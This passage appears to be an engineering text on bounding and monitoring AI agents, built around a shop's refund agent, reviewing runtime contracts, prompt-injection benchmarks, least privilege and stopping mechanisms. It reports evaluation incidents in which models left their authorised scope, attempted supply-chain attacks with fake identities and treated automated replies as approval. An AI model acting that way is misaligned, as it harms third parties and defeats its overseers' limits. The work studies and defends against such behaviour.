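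The same guarantee would allow a $40 refund to a stranger's account, because this contract doesn't use ContrAgent's predicate for comparing accounts. The guarantee would also allow two refunds of $25, because the amount predicate checks each call separately. The shop could add a limit of one refund per session, but the counters start from zero in each new session, so the payment provider still has to reject a second refund for the same item.

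Limits like the $42 tend to change more often than the rest of a contract. Song suggests moving them into a separate document with its own version number when they change faster than the behaviour or when several contracts share them. The shop could then lower its limit before Christmas without reopening the approval rules.

### Results on customer-service procedures

SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, gives agents a written procedure to follow in each of seven fields, such as banking, hotels and healthcare. The procedure permits the requested action in some tasks and forbids it in others. Xiao and colleagues tested gemini-2.5-flash, an old Google model, on 40 tasks in each field and averaged three runs. *Success* is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and *safety* is the share of forbidden tasks that the agent correctly left undone or the system blocked.

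| How the rules were applied | Success | Safety | Typical extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | None |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent's contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

Prompted rules and the language-model judge made the agent safer mainly by also stopping it from completing legitimate customer requests. This problem got worse as procedures got longer. With one or two rules in the prompt, the agent completed 87% of permitted tasks, but with ten or more it completed only 18%. With contracts, it completed at least 77% for procedures of every length.

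Safety also depended less on the model with contracts than with prompted rules. When Xiao and colleagues switched to the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite, safety fell from 94% to 45% with prompted rules but stayed at 98% with contracts. Success with contracts fell from 90% to 68%, because a monitor can block an agent's wrong actions but can't make the agent competent. A current model would probably follow prompted rules better than either of these models, so the advantage of contracts over prompting may be smaller today.

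SOPBench is also a favourable test for contracts because its procedures come as structured trees of conditions, which Xiao and colleagues compiled directly. A shop with a returns policy in ordinary prose has to translate it first and could make mistakes. The test therefore shows that ContrAgent enforces clear rules well, but it gives little evidence of how well anyone can extract clear rules from an unclear policy.

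Contracts did less well on recorded SOPBench runs by 23 models. They caught about 75% of the unsafe runs overall, and only 55% of the 95 unsafe runs by gemini-2.5-flash, the model from the live test. False alarms affected under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to requirements that their contracts didn't cover. That explanation is hard to reconcile with 98% safety in the live test, so a careful buyer would want to know why the results differ before relying on the higher figure.

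Even 98% safety could be far too low for the refund desk. If 10,000 requests a year come from customers who aren't entitled to a refund and 2% of them get through, the shop makes 200 wrongful refunds, ten times its limit of 1 in 500 such requests. The true rate may be better than 98%, since safety was 100% in six of the seven fields and Xiao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the seventh to the scoring. But 280 tasks are too few to show that an agent can meet the shop's limit.

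### Results on hidden instructions and unsafe records

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a calendar entry. The AgentDojo benchmark measures how often this tricks an agent into doing what the attacker wants. Xiao and colleagues replayed published recordings from 22 models, without running the agents again, and checked which calls their contracts would have blocked.

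The contracts treat a value as untrusted if it appears in a tool's output but not in the user's own message. They block calls that would, for example, send money or data to an untrusted recipient, unless that recipient is a legitimate target for the task. The contracts, which were written without knowledge of the attacks, reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked 0.8% of legitimate work.

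Xiao and colleagues also report a rate of 1.7%, but for contracts they had derived from recordings of the same attacks. They acknowledge that this figure is useful for diagnosing the system but doesn't show how well the system would handle a new attack.

Even the 5.3% depends on information that a real shop wouldn't have, because the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference answers. On GPT-4o, the contracts that didn't rely on knowledge of the attacks cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%. A competing defence, in which a language model removes tools the task doesn't need, cut it to 6.8% and completed the same share of ordinary tasks (71.8%), but added about 500 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.16 for ContrAgent. When a customer takes several minutes to request a refund, an extra half second is worth accepting for fewer successful attacks.

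The definition of "untrusted" also fits a personal assistant better than a shop's refund desk. It excludes whatever the user types, but the shop's user is a member of the public who may be the attacker. If a customer asks for a refund to a new account, the shop should compare that account with the one that paid, whoever supplied the number.

Another benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether an evaluator can recognise unsafe behaviour after the fact. It contains 571 records of agents at work, 301 of them unsafe. ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe records, missing about 39, and 97% of its alarms were correct, with about 8 false alarms. Its combined score for the two percentages was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for the human baseline. AgentAuditor, which uses a language model with a memory of earlier cases, did better still.

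ContrAgent was developed from Sponsio Labs' open-source software, and two of its three authors list an affiliation with the company, so they have a commercial interest in good results. They have published the code, so others can repeat the tests.

### What rules about tool calls miss

Most of the attacks that got past ContrAgent on AgentDojo involved no malicious tool call. The injected text stopped the agent from working or made it write something harmful in its reply. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call using only legitimate values. Xiao and colleagues similarly say that the R-Judge records they missed depended on the meaning of what happened rather than on the procedure.

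The terms of the refund agent's specification divide along the same line:

| Term | How the shop can check it |
|---|---|
| Pay only the account that made the purchase | Code, before the payment |
| Pay at most $200 | Code, before the payment |
| Confirm every refund | Code, at the end of the session |
| Pay for a "faulty" item only if it is faulty | Staff, on a sample |
| Describe the policy correctly | Staff or a language model, on a sample |

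A contract can require an approval before every refund, but checking that term doesn't show whether the approval was right. If the approval tool accepts the agent's word that a lamp is faulty, a customer can lie about the lamp and the refund will still pass every check. Most of the 20 wrongful refunds in the shop's budget will probably be of this kind.

ContrAgent's monitor also relies on the software around the agent to record every call accurately. If the agent reached the payment system another way, such as through a general tool for running code, the refund predicate would never become true.

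### Contracts that allow recovery

Some rules don't need to hold at every moment. If the agent writes one curt message and a polite one straight afterwards, most owners will be satisfied. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds this tolerance into the contract. A *hard* rule, such as a spending limit, allows no violations. A *soft* rule, such as a professional tone, allows a violation if the agent recovers within a set number of steps. The contract also includes a recovery procedure, such as having the model rewrite its answer or calling in a person.

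Language models are unpredictable, so Bhardwaj defines satisfaction with probabilities. An agent *(p, δ, k)-satisfies* a contract over a session if both of these statements are true:

- With probability at least p, it keeps every hard rule throughout the session.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it keeps drops below 1 − δ, that share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

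Bhardwaj gives the example of p = 0.99, δ = 0.10 and k = 3. With ten soft rules, the agent could break one at any time, and would have three steps to recover if it broke more. But p = 0.99 is very loose for the hard rules. If each of the shop's 200,000 requests is one session, the agent could break a hard rule in 2,000 of them. The shop needs p = 0.9999 to meet its limit on wrongful refunds, and it wants p = 1 for payments to strangers.

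Recovery makes long sessions look much more reliable. Suppose an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If recovery works 95% of the time, the chance of an unrepaired violation at any one step is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The chance of at least one in 100 steps is then at most 0.05, so at least 95% of sessions end with no unrepaired violation. But that 95% includes sessions with violations that the agent later repaired. Counting those as successes is reasonable for lapses in tone, but not for a refund sent to the wrong account, which a retry can't reverse.

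### The drift bound

Bhardwaj also tries to limit *drift*, the tendency of an agent to stray from its instructions in a long conversation. His drift score D runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of rules the agent is breaking with a measure of how far its recent mix of actions differs from a well-behaved reference. He assumes that D changes over time according to this equation:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

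Here α is the rate at which the agent strays, γ is the strength of the correction, and σ dW is random noise. The correction γD grows as the agent strays further. Drift stops rising on average when γD equals α, so its long-run average is α/γ. If α is 0.02 and γ is 0.2, the average is 0.1, and doubling γ would halve it. The chance that D exceeds its average by more than η is at most exp(−γη²/σ²).

The mathematics is standard, and the bound holds if agents behave as the equation describes. That requires α, γ and σ to stay constant, the correction to be proportional to the drift, and the session to last long enough for D to settle. Bhardwaj concedes that short sessions may not meet the last condition. A customer who finds a new way to pressure the agent could also change α mid-conversation. The paper's main condition, γ > α, is a very weak guarantee by itself because it only keeps the average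 drift below 1, which the score can't exceed anyway.

### What the 1,980 sessions show

Bhardwaj tested the contracts in simulated conversations with a financial adviser, in four experiments:

| Experiment | Sessions | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| With and without a contract, seven models | 420 | 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session with a contract, 0 to 0.3 without |
| Longer conversations, four models | 240 | Highest drift 0.264 with a contract, no score without |
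| Adversarial prompts, four models | 720 | At least 91% of hard rules kept after the attack, with a contract |
| Parts of the contract removed, four models | 600 | Reliability score about 0.2 lower without recovery |

In the comparison, agents with a contract had far more soft violations than agents without one. Bhardwaj calls this a transparency effect, arguing that contracts reveal violations that were already there, just as new software tests reveal old bugs. But the same evaluator also checked the agents without a contract, against the same rules. GPT-5.2 had no soft violations in 30 sessions without seeing the rules, and about six per session with them in its prompt. Either the long list of rules made the agents behave worse, or the evaluator treated the two groups differently, and neither explanation supports Bhardwaj's claim.

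The results for hard rules are more encouraging, but the gains are modest. Mistral Large 3 followed 88.2% of them with a contract and 83.8% without one, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed 94.6% with and 91.4% without. The other five models followed nearly all of them either way. The software recorded violations of hard rules without blocking them, so the improvement probably came from putting the rules in the prompt. The language model GPT-4o-mini judged every session, including its own.

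The evidence for the drift bound is weak. GPT-5.2's drift score stayed at about 0.083 for eight turns and then climbed to 0.169 by the twelfth, when the session ended. Drift rose in the second half for the other three models too, so nobody knows where it would have settled. Because agents without a contract received no drift score, the experiment can't show that contracts reduced drift.

According to the equation, removing recovery should have increased drift. But each model's average drift was the same to three decimal places with and without recovery, and the number of soft violations didn't change either. Such exact matches are surprising in sessions that Bhardwaj describes as independent. The reliability score did fall, but largely because recovery is one of its components. Someone else should repeat the experiment before an owner relies on it. That may be difficult, because a patent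 application is pending and he says the release of the software and benchmark depends on intellectual property clearance.

Putting a contract's rules in the prompt can trigger content filters. Microsoft's stricter filter blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate conversations because the contract's text contained phrases such as "prohibited" and "session termination". Bhardwaj had to soften the wording and use a more lenient filter. A monitor outside the model avoids this problem because its rules never pass through the filter.

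The definition of (p, δ, k)-satisfaction may remain useful after these experiments are superseded. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) assumes this definition in its study of several contracted agents working together.

### AgentSpec and the choice between them

A shop with a handful of simple rules may not need temporal logic. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is a transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. The agent can therefore pay the son immediately, but it needs the user's confirmation to pay a new colleague named Bob. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action or have the language model reconsider its plan.

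In tests by Wang and colleagues, such rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and all the hazardous actions in a set of household-robot tasks. The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Wang and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues | Bhardwaj |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rule describes | An event and the conditions at that moment | The order and number of actions in a session, under stated assumptions | Hard rules for the whole session, and soft rules with time to recover |
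| How the system finds a violation | Checks defined for each field of use | Ordinary code | A language model, in the main tests |
| What happens next | Ask the user, reconsider, substitute an action or stop | Block, redirect or escalate | Try to correct soft violations, record hard ones |

A rule with a trigger and a check is enough for the refund agent's limits on accounts and amounts. The shop needs something like ContrAgent when a rule depends on earlier events in the session. Bhardwaj's soft rules are worth borrowing for matters like tone, provided that software blocks violations of the hard rules. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the owner cryptographically sign each version of the rules and that the system issue a signed receipt when it applies them. This would work with any of these approaches, and in a dispute the shop could prove which limit was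 in force on the day of a refund.

A language model can do only part of the work of writing the rules, whichever language the shop chooses. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 draft rules for the household robots. Of the actions these rules flagged, 96% were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. Translating each formula back into English, as ContrAgent does, helps a reviewer find a wrong rule. To find a missing rule, the reviewer has to check which formula covers each sentence of the returns policy.

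## Bounding where and on what the system may act

A missing rule does less harm if the agent can't do much. The refund agent's specification has no rule against deleting customers' accounts, and it doesn't need one as long as the agent has no tool that deletes them. Engineers can bound an agent by limiting the situations it handles, the tools and data it uses, and the authority it acts under.

| Bound | The refund agent | A request outside it |
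|---|---|---|
| Situations | Purchases from the shop's own site, by customers who have logged in | A refund for a lamp that another company sold |
| Tools and data | Read the orders and payments of the customer who is asking, and write refunds | A question about a neighbour's order |
| Authority | Refunds of up to $200, to the account that paid | A justified refund of $250 |

The shop's one-page specification let the agent read all orders and payments. The table narrows this to the records of the customer who is asking, since the agent never needs anyone else's.

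Authority needs a separate entry because of cases like the $250 refund. The engineers built the agent for such requests, and its payment tool could send the money, but the owner has allowed it to spend only $200. An employee with a higher limit can make the same payment. A higher limit wouldn't help with the lamp from another company, because the agent doesn't have that company's policy.

### How a vehicle detects the edge of its domain

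Makers of automated vehicles have the most developed method for bounding situations, the operational design domain. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, ties each domain to a particular driving feature. The 2023 standard ISO 34503 provides a common list of attributes under three headings: scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as rain and light; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic and the vehicle's own speed.

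Suppose a feature is meant for motorways on an approved map, in daylight, with no snow and at most light rain, at up to 100 kilometres per hour. The vehicle can check all of these conditions by comparing its position with the map, reading the clock and speedometer, and measuring rain with a windscreen sensor. Some exits from the domain are easy to predict, such as when the map shows that the motorway ends in two kilometres. Fog may give almost no warning, and it also blinds the cameras meant to detect it. Engineers therefore have to set the limits with a margin, so that the vehicle can still drive safely for a while after reaching one.

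The required next step depends on the level of automation. At Level 3, the system must ask a person to take over, early enough for them to respond. At Level 4, it must reach a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside, without relying on anyone. At either level, the feature should not switch on outside its domain.

Handing over to a person is easier for a refund system than for an automated car. A refund request can wait over a weekend, whereas a car at 100 kilometres per hour covers 28 metres in every second its driver takes to look up from a phone.

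### Does a conversation have a domain?

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes operational design domains for AI systems in general, and notes that earlier ones covered only driving attributes. Some attributes of the refund agent's domain can be checked directly, much as a car can check for rain. The shop's software can check the login, the seller, the price, the currency and the age of the payment records before the model reads the request. If each of these five attributes has four possible values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, few enough for testers to try them all.

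The customer's message is harder to describe this way. Suppose two customers each want $80 back for a lamp that arrived last week. One says the switch is broken. The other pastes in an email, apparently from the shop's manager, that promises her a refund for any reason. The two requests match on every attribute on the shop's list, but the testers may never have tried anything like the second. The shop could add an attribute for pasted emails, but customers would still send other things that nobody had thought to list.

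Engineers can train software to flag messages that look unlike those in the tests. However, they also have to test that software on past messages, so it may fail on the same new messages as the agent. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on language-model agents, calls this a key open problem. If situations drift from those for which engineers certified the domain, the verdict "inside the domain" may become unreliable.

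The same paper has two ideas that a refund desk can use. First, a domain should cover what is legitimate as well as what is possible. In the paper's example, a robot can cross a crowded hospital corridor, but the hospital bars robots from it at certain hours. A shop might similarly bar refunds on gift cards while its accountants close the year. Second, a doubtful situation can trigger a tighter limit instead of a stop. The robot may use a badly lit corridor if it keeps below a set speed. The refund agent could handle requests in a language the shop has hardly tested it in, but only for refunds up to $30.

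The paper also treats every later guarantee as void once the agent leaves its domain. If the agent made 1 wrongful refund in 10,000 requests on the shop's own sales, the owner can't use that rate to predict errors on sales by other companies. The shop should therefore enforce in software the attributes that software can check, but it should not assume that these checks bound what customers might write. It has to rely on the $200 limit and the error budget to keep mistakes in handling that text affordable.

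### Least privilege

Limits on tools and data are older than limits on situations. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of *least privilege*, under which every program and user should work with the fewest permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or an attack. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have caused the problem.

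They added that a system should list what it permits and refuse everything else. If an engineer leaves something off a list of permissions, the program can't do its job and somebody complains, whereas an omission from a list of prohibitions lets the program do too much and may go unnoticed for years.

Both principles matter more for agents than for ordinary programs. An ordinary program with too many permissions usually never uses the extra ones, because nothing in its code calls for them. A language-model agent chooses each step from the actions available to it, so it may try an extra permission when the intended method fails.

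*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) contrasts general-purpose agents, some of which can see a user's whole screen and control the keyboard and mouse, with domain-specific agents, which have only the tools for their task. In its example, an airline's agent can look up tickets and issue refunds but can't browse the internet or run its own code. The refund agent should have the same restrictions. Without a tool for running code, it can't reach the payment system by an unmonitored route.

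Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) states least privilege as a condition that engineers can check. Let G be the permissions that the owner gave the agent and T the permissions that a tool declares. When the agent uses the tool, its actual permissions P must lie within both sets at every moment:

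P ⊆ G ∩ T

Suppose the owner lets the agent read orders, read payments and write refunds. The payment tool can write refunds and change a customer's bank details. Writing refunds is the only action that the owner permits and the tool can perform, so the agent can't use the tool to change bank details.

The framework also requires a tool's definition at each call to be identical to the one the user approved. Otherwise the maker of the payment tool could release an update that adds a function for paying new accounts, giving the agent a power the owner never considered.

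Permissions can also be short-lived. When a customer opens a request, the shop's software could issue a credential that covers only that customer's orders and expires after 15 minutes. Until then, a thief could use it only to refund that customer's purchases to the account that paid for them. A permanent credential for the whole shop would expose every order until somebody noticed the theft.

### AgentBound: owner-signed rules and expiring permissions

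A credential for refunds of up to $200 can't settle whether a particular $150 refund should go out today. Perhaps a manager has to approve refunds during a sale. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, the proposal for signed rules and receipts, uses a similar refund example to show that permission is only one of the checks an action needs. Its system, AgentBound, checks each proposed action against three authorities:

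| Authority | What it settles | A $150 refund during a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated authorisation | Whether the agent has permission for this kind of action | Permit |
| The owner's signed rules | Whether the action suits the present circumstances | Review by a manager |
| The site's action contract | What the action changes, who will see it and whether anyone can reverse it | Permit |

The strictest answer applies, so the agent must wait for a manager to review this refund. If she approves it, the agent pays. But her approval can't let the agent pay $250, because a review doesn't widen the agent's authorisation. Somebody would have to change the authorisation.

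AgentBound also covers agents that run unattended. Suppose the refund agent handles a batch of requests every night. The owner signs a *standing delegation*, which sets the agent's maximum scope, its schedule and an expiry date. The agent can't pay anyone with this document. Before each batch, the system uses it to create a short-lived *task delegation* that names the current version of the owner's rules. If the owner lowers the limit to $100 at six in the evening, that night's batch runs under the new limit without any change to the agent.

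Nobody has published evidence that AgentBound works. The paper describes a benchmark that includes an *escape rate*, the share of rule-breaking actions that get through, but leaves the results to a future release. It also excludes prompt injection from its threat model and acknowledges that the system is only as good as the rules people write for it. For example, if the owner's rules don't mention sales, the system won't block the $150 refund.

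*AgentBound* (2025) reports results for a separate system with the same name. The software generates a list of permissions for an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent, and then enforces the list. The study collected the 296 most popular servers, and the developers who responded judged 80.9% of the generated lists correct without changes. Enforcement stopped several malicious servers and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

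These results suggest that enforcing narrow permissions takes very little computing time and that software can draft most of the permission lists. But about one list in five still needed a correction, so a person has to review them all. The reviewer should look hardest for permissions that are too broad because, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, these cause no complaints.

### Stating a bound and enforcing it

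The shop can write "use only the refund tool" in the agent's prompt, or it can give the agent no other tool. The prompt is easier to change and can cover things that software doesn't recognise, such as promising a customer special treatment. But the prompt works only when the model follows it. On SOPBench, prompted rules also stopped the agent from completing many legitimate requests.

Independent evaluators' tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, give a rough idea of what a written prohibition achieves. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, summarises the results. The model attacked simulated targets outside its scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet use, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited internet use.

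The prohibition cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%, a large effect for one instruction. But 0.4% is still forty times the refund agent's limit for wrongful refunds, and the owner tolerates no payments to strangers' accounts. The result shows that a prompt can make a violation rare without making it impossible, though the rates themselves don't carry over to a refund desk, where the work is easier and nobody has asked the agent to attack anything.

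Whether a newer model appears better or worse than an older one can depend on the test. After its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But a British government test before Astra's release found Astra to be the worse of the two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026, revised six days after release) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

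### Agents that left their scope in 2026

The British test came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the abilities and risks of advanced models. It had reason to look for this behaviour because agents had already left their scope during one of its evaluations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in late July, in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. The worst was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, using fake identities to win its maintainer's approval. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

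The main problem was a missing boundary. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not told the agents to leave outside systems and people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within its intended scope. That mistake can't fully explain the misbehaviour, which also occurred in runs where the prompt was correct.

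The number of actions also depended on the model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

AISI and Anthropic later examined how much Mythos 5's behaviour depended on what it had been told. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, edited to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, and the model often agreed that the attack would be harmful before going ahead.

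Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. An owner who relies on the model's restraint as a boundary could therefore lose most of it by changing models.

Anthropic's own evaluations had also gone wrong earlier in the summer, when its models gained access to the systems of three organisations because an outside company's testing environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The operators had told the model that it was in a simulation with no network, according to the Ukrainian trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение's *Модель Mythos від Anthropic створювала фейкові особистості для обману людей*. That false statement was the only boundary, and a model that believed it had reason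 to think that every system it could reach was part of the exercise, so it would be unfair to say that the model disregarded an instruction.

The clearest evidence of disregarded instructions comes from AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, which took place entirely in simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. The filters against cyberattacks were again off. When AISI reworded the instructions to limit the scope explicitly to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

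Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A refund desk could easily make the same mistake with an automatic message such as "Thanks, we trust you to sort this out". The rule "no refund before approval" should therefore require an approval that the payment system can trace to a named employee.

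AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result. Based on the transcripts and the earlier incidents, the institute thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that existing protections would not be enough for future models. It is unclear from these reports whether GPT-6.1 ignored clear limits or was given no clear limits. OpenAI had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin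 en gelişmiş siber testini*.

These tests all gave capable models hard computer security tasks, usually with safeguards off, so the shop can't use them to estimate how often a refund agent would misbehave. They are still relevant to where to put the boundary. AISI concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". It now requires a reason for every grant of internet access, which it previously allowed by default in such tests.

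Enforced boundaries can fail as well. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran a test in December with the internet off, but a setup error put the models further inside the simulated network than the researchers intended. Before the refund agent goes into service, somebody at the shop should log in with its credentials and try to pay a stranger, read another customer's order and open an outside website. This takes an afternoon and would reveal the kind of mistake that AISI and Anthropic's partner discovered only later.

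### What narrow bounds cost

A narrower scope leaves more work for people. Suppose 10% of the shop's requests are for more than $200. Staff then decide 20,000 of them a year, or 80 every working day, which takes nearly seven hours a day at five minutes each. If the owner raises the limit to $500, perhaps only 20 a day remain, which saves about 1,250 hours a year. The permitted loss from 20 wrongful refunds rises from $4,000 to $10,000. The owner would accept up to $6,000 in extra losses to save 1,250 hours, or less than $5 for each hour saved.

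On these figures the $200 limit looks too strict. But the calculation assumes that the agent still makes only 20 wrongful refunds. Larger refunds attract more determined fraud, and the agent may be worse at judging claims about a $450 coffee machine than about an $80 lamp. The owner could test this by having the agent record what it would have decided on the larger requests while staff continue to decide them. After a few months, the shop would have several thousand pairs of decisions to compare, which should be enough to find out whether the agent is much worse at expensive items.

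Narrow bounds also tempt people to remove them. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that users will apply protection correctly only if it is easy to use. *Android Permissions* (Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, 2012) found that 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested when they installed it. Users are likely to pay just as little attention to an agent that keeps asking for access, and the quickest way to stop the questions is to grant everything at once.

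AISI's open internet connection was a convenience of this kind. The agents needed to download some tools, and full access was the simplest way to let them. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

A firm boundary can reduce how often a system asks for permission. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that its programming agent asked 84% less often in internal use once it worked inside a *sandbox*, an enclosure that limits which files and websites it can reach. Within those limits, the agent could act without asking. The figure comes from the company that sells the agent, and it doesn't measure mistakes. But it suggests that an owner can sometimes avoid both constant interruptions and unlimited access.

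Researchers have published much less about how much useful work narrow permissions prevent. Xiao and colleagues' contracts lowered the agent's success rate on SOPBench by only one percentage point, but those contracts enforced the benchmark's own procedures and did not remove tools a task might have needed. The shop can collect the missing figure by recording which bound caused each hand-over. If most hand-overs come from the $200 limit, the limit is the first thing for the owner to review, and the ban on strangers' accounts can stay.

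## Brakes: detecting a limit and stopping in time

An agent can stay within every bound and still lose a lot of money. The $200 limit on each refund doesn't stop a faulty agent from paying $200 a thousand times in one night. The refund agent's specification therefore has two brakes. Automatic payment stops when staff confirm 5 wrongful refunds within 30 days, or when payouts in one hour pass $5,000.

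### The five links

A brake is a chain of five links: a signal, a threshold, a decision to stop, an actuation that carries out the stop, and a reset that lets work resume. Any of them can fail:

| Link | The hourly brake | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The payment system adds up the last hour's refunds | The total arrives late or leaves out some refunds |
| Threshold | $5,000 | It is too high to catch a fault, or so low that it trips every December |
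| Decision | Software orders the stop | A person has to order it, and is asleep |
| Actuation | The payment system rejects the agent's credential | The order goes to the agent, which carries on paying |
| Reset | A manager restores payment after finding the cause | Payment resumes automatically and the fault returns |

A brake should work even when the model fails to follow instructions, so adding "make no more payments" to the prompt is not enough. The stop button that the EU AI Act requires for some high-risk systems lets a supervisor halt the system, but the supervisor also needs a signal for when to press it.

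The reset needs as much thought as the stop. If payments resumed automatically at the start of each hour, a persistent fault could pay out $5,000 every hour, or $120,000 a day, without ever exceeding the limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls a brake *latched* if it stays on until a separate condition releases it, and *unlatched* if it releases as soon as the signal returns to normal. The refund agent's hourly brake should be latched.

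### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had some of these links but had not connected them. On 1 August 2012 its order system malfunctioned for 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million per minute.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains that a technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that signalled to this code when an order was complete, and had never retested the code. When customers' orders activated the old code, the server kept buying and selling shares for orders that it had already filled. It made 4 million trades from 212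 customer orders.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified the error, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight also had a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

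Knight left the decision to people watching a screen that showed positions but not the limits, and that lagged when trading was heavy. It also had no procedure for halting the order system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too.

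Since 2011, an SEC rule has required brokers with direct access to the market to have controls that block erroneous orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, before they reach an exchange. The chief executive must certify the controls. Knight's chief executive had done so, but the certification was defective. According to the SEC (2013), Knight mostly listed the controls it already had and confirmed that they worked as intended, when it should have considered what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. The shop can avoid this mistake by making a test copy of the agent pay the same refund repeatedly and checking that the payments stop.

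### Stopping before the money leaves

The loss beyond a system's limit is roughly the rate of loss multiplied by the delay in stopping. Suppose a fault makes the refund agent pay two $200 refunds per second. If software totals the payments every five minutes, $120,000 can go out between checks. If the payment system instead adds each refund to the total before releasing it, it can reject the refund that would exceed the $5,000 limit.

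The brake on confirmed wrongful refunds is much slower. Suppose a new model wrongly pays one request in 100, or about 5.5 a day. Staff check a tenth of the payments, two weeks after they go out. They confirm the fifth wrongful refund after about 23 days. By then the agent has made more than 120 wrongful refunds, six times the year's budget. This brake can end a long run of errors, but it can't keep the shop within its limit after a sudden change.

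An action that nobody can reverse therefore needs a check beforehand, such as the temporal-logic monitors that reject a forbidden tool call before it runs. Where no good check exists, the shop can make the action reversible for a while. If it holds each refund for a day, staff have time to cancel a suspicious batch, but honest customers wait a day longer.

### The Simplex architecture

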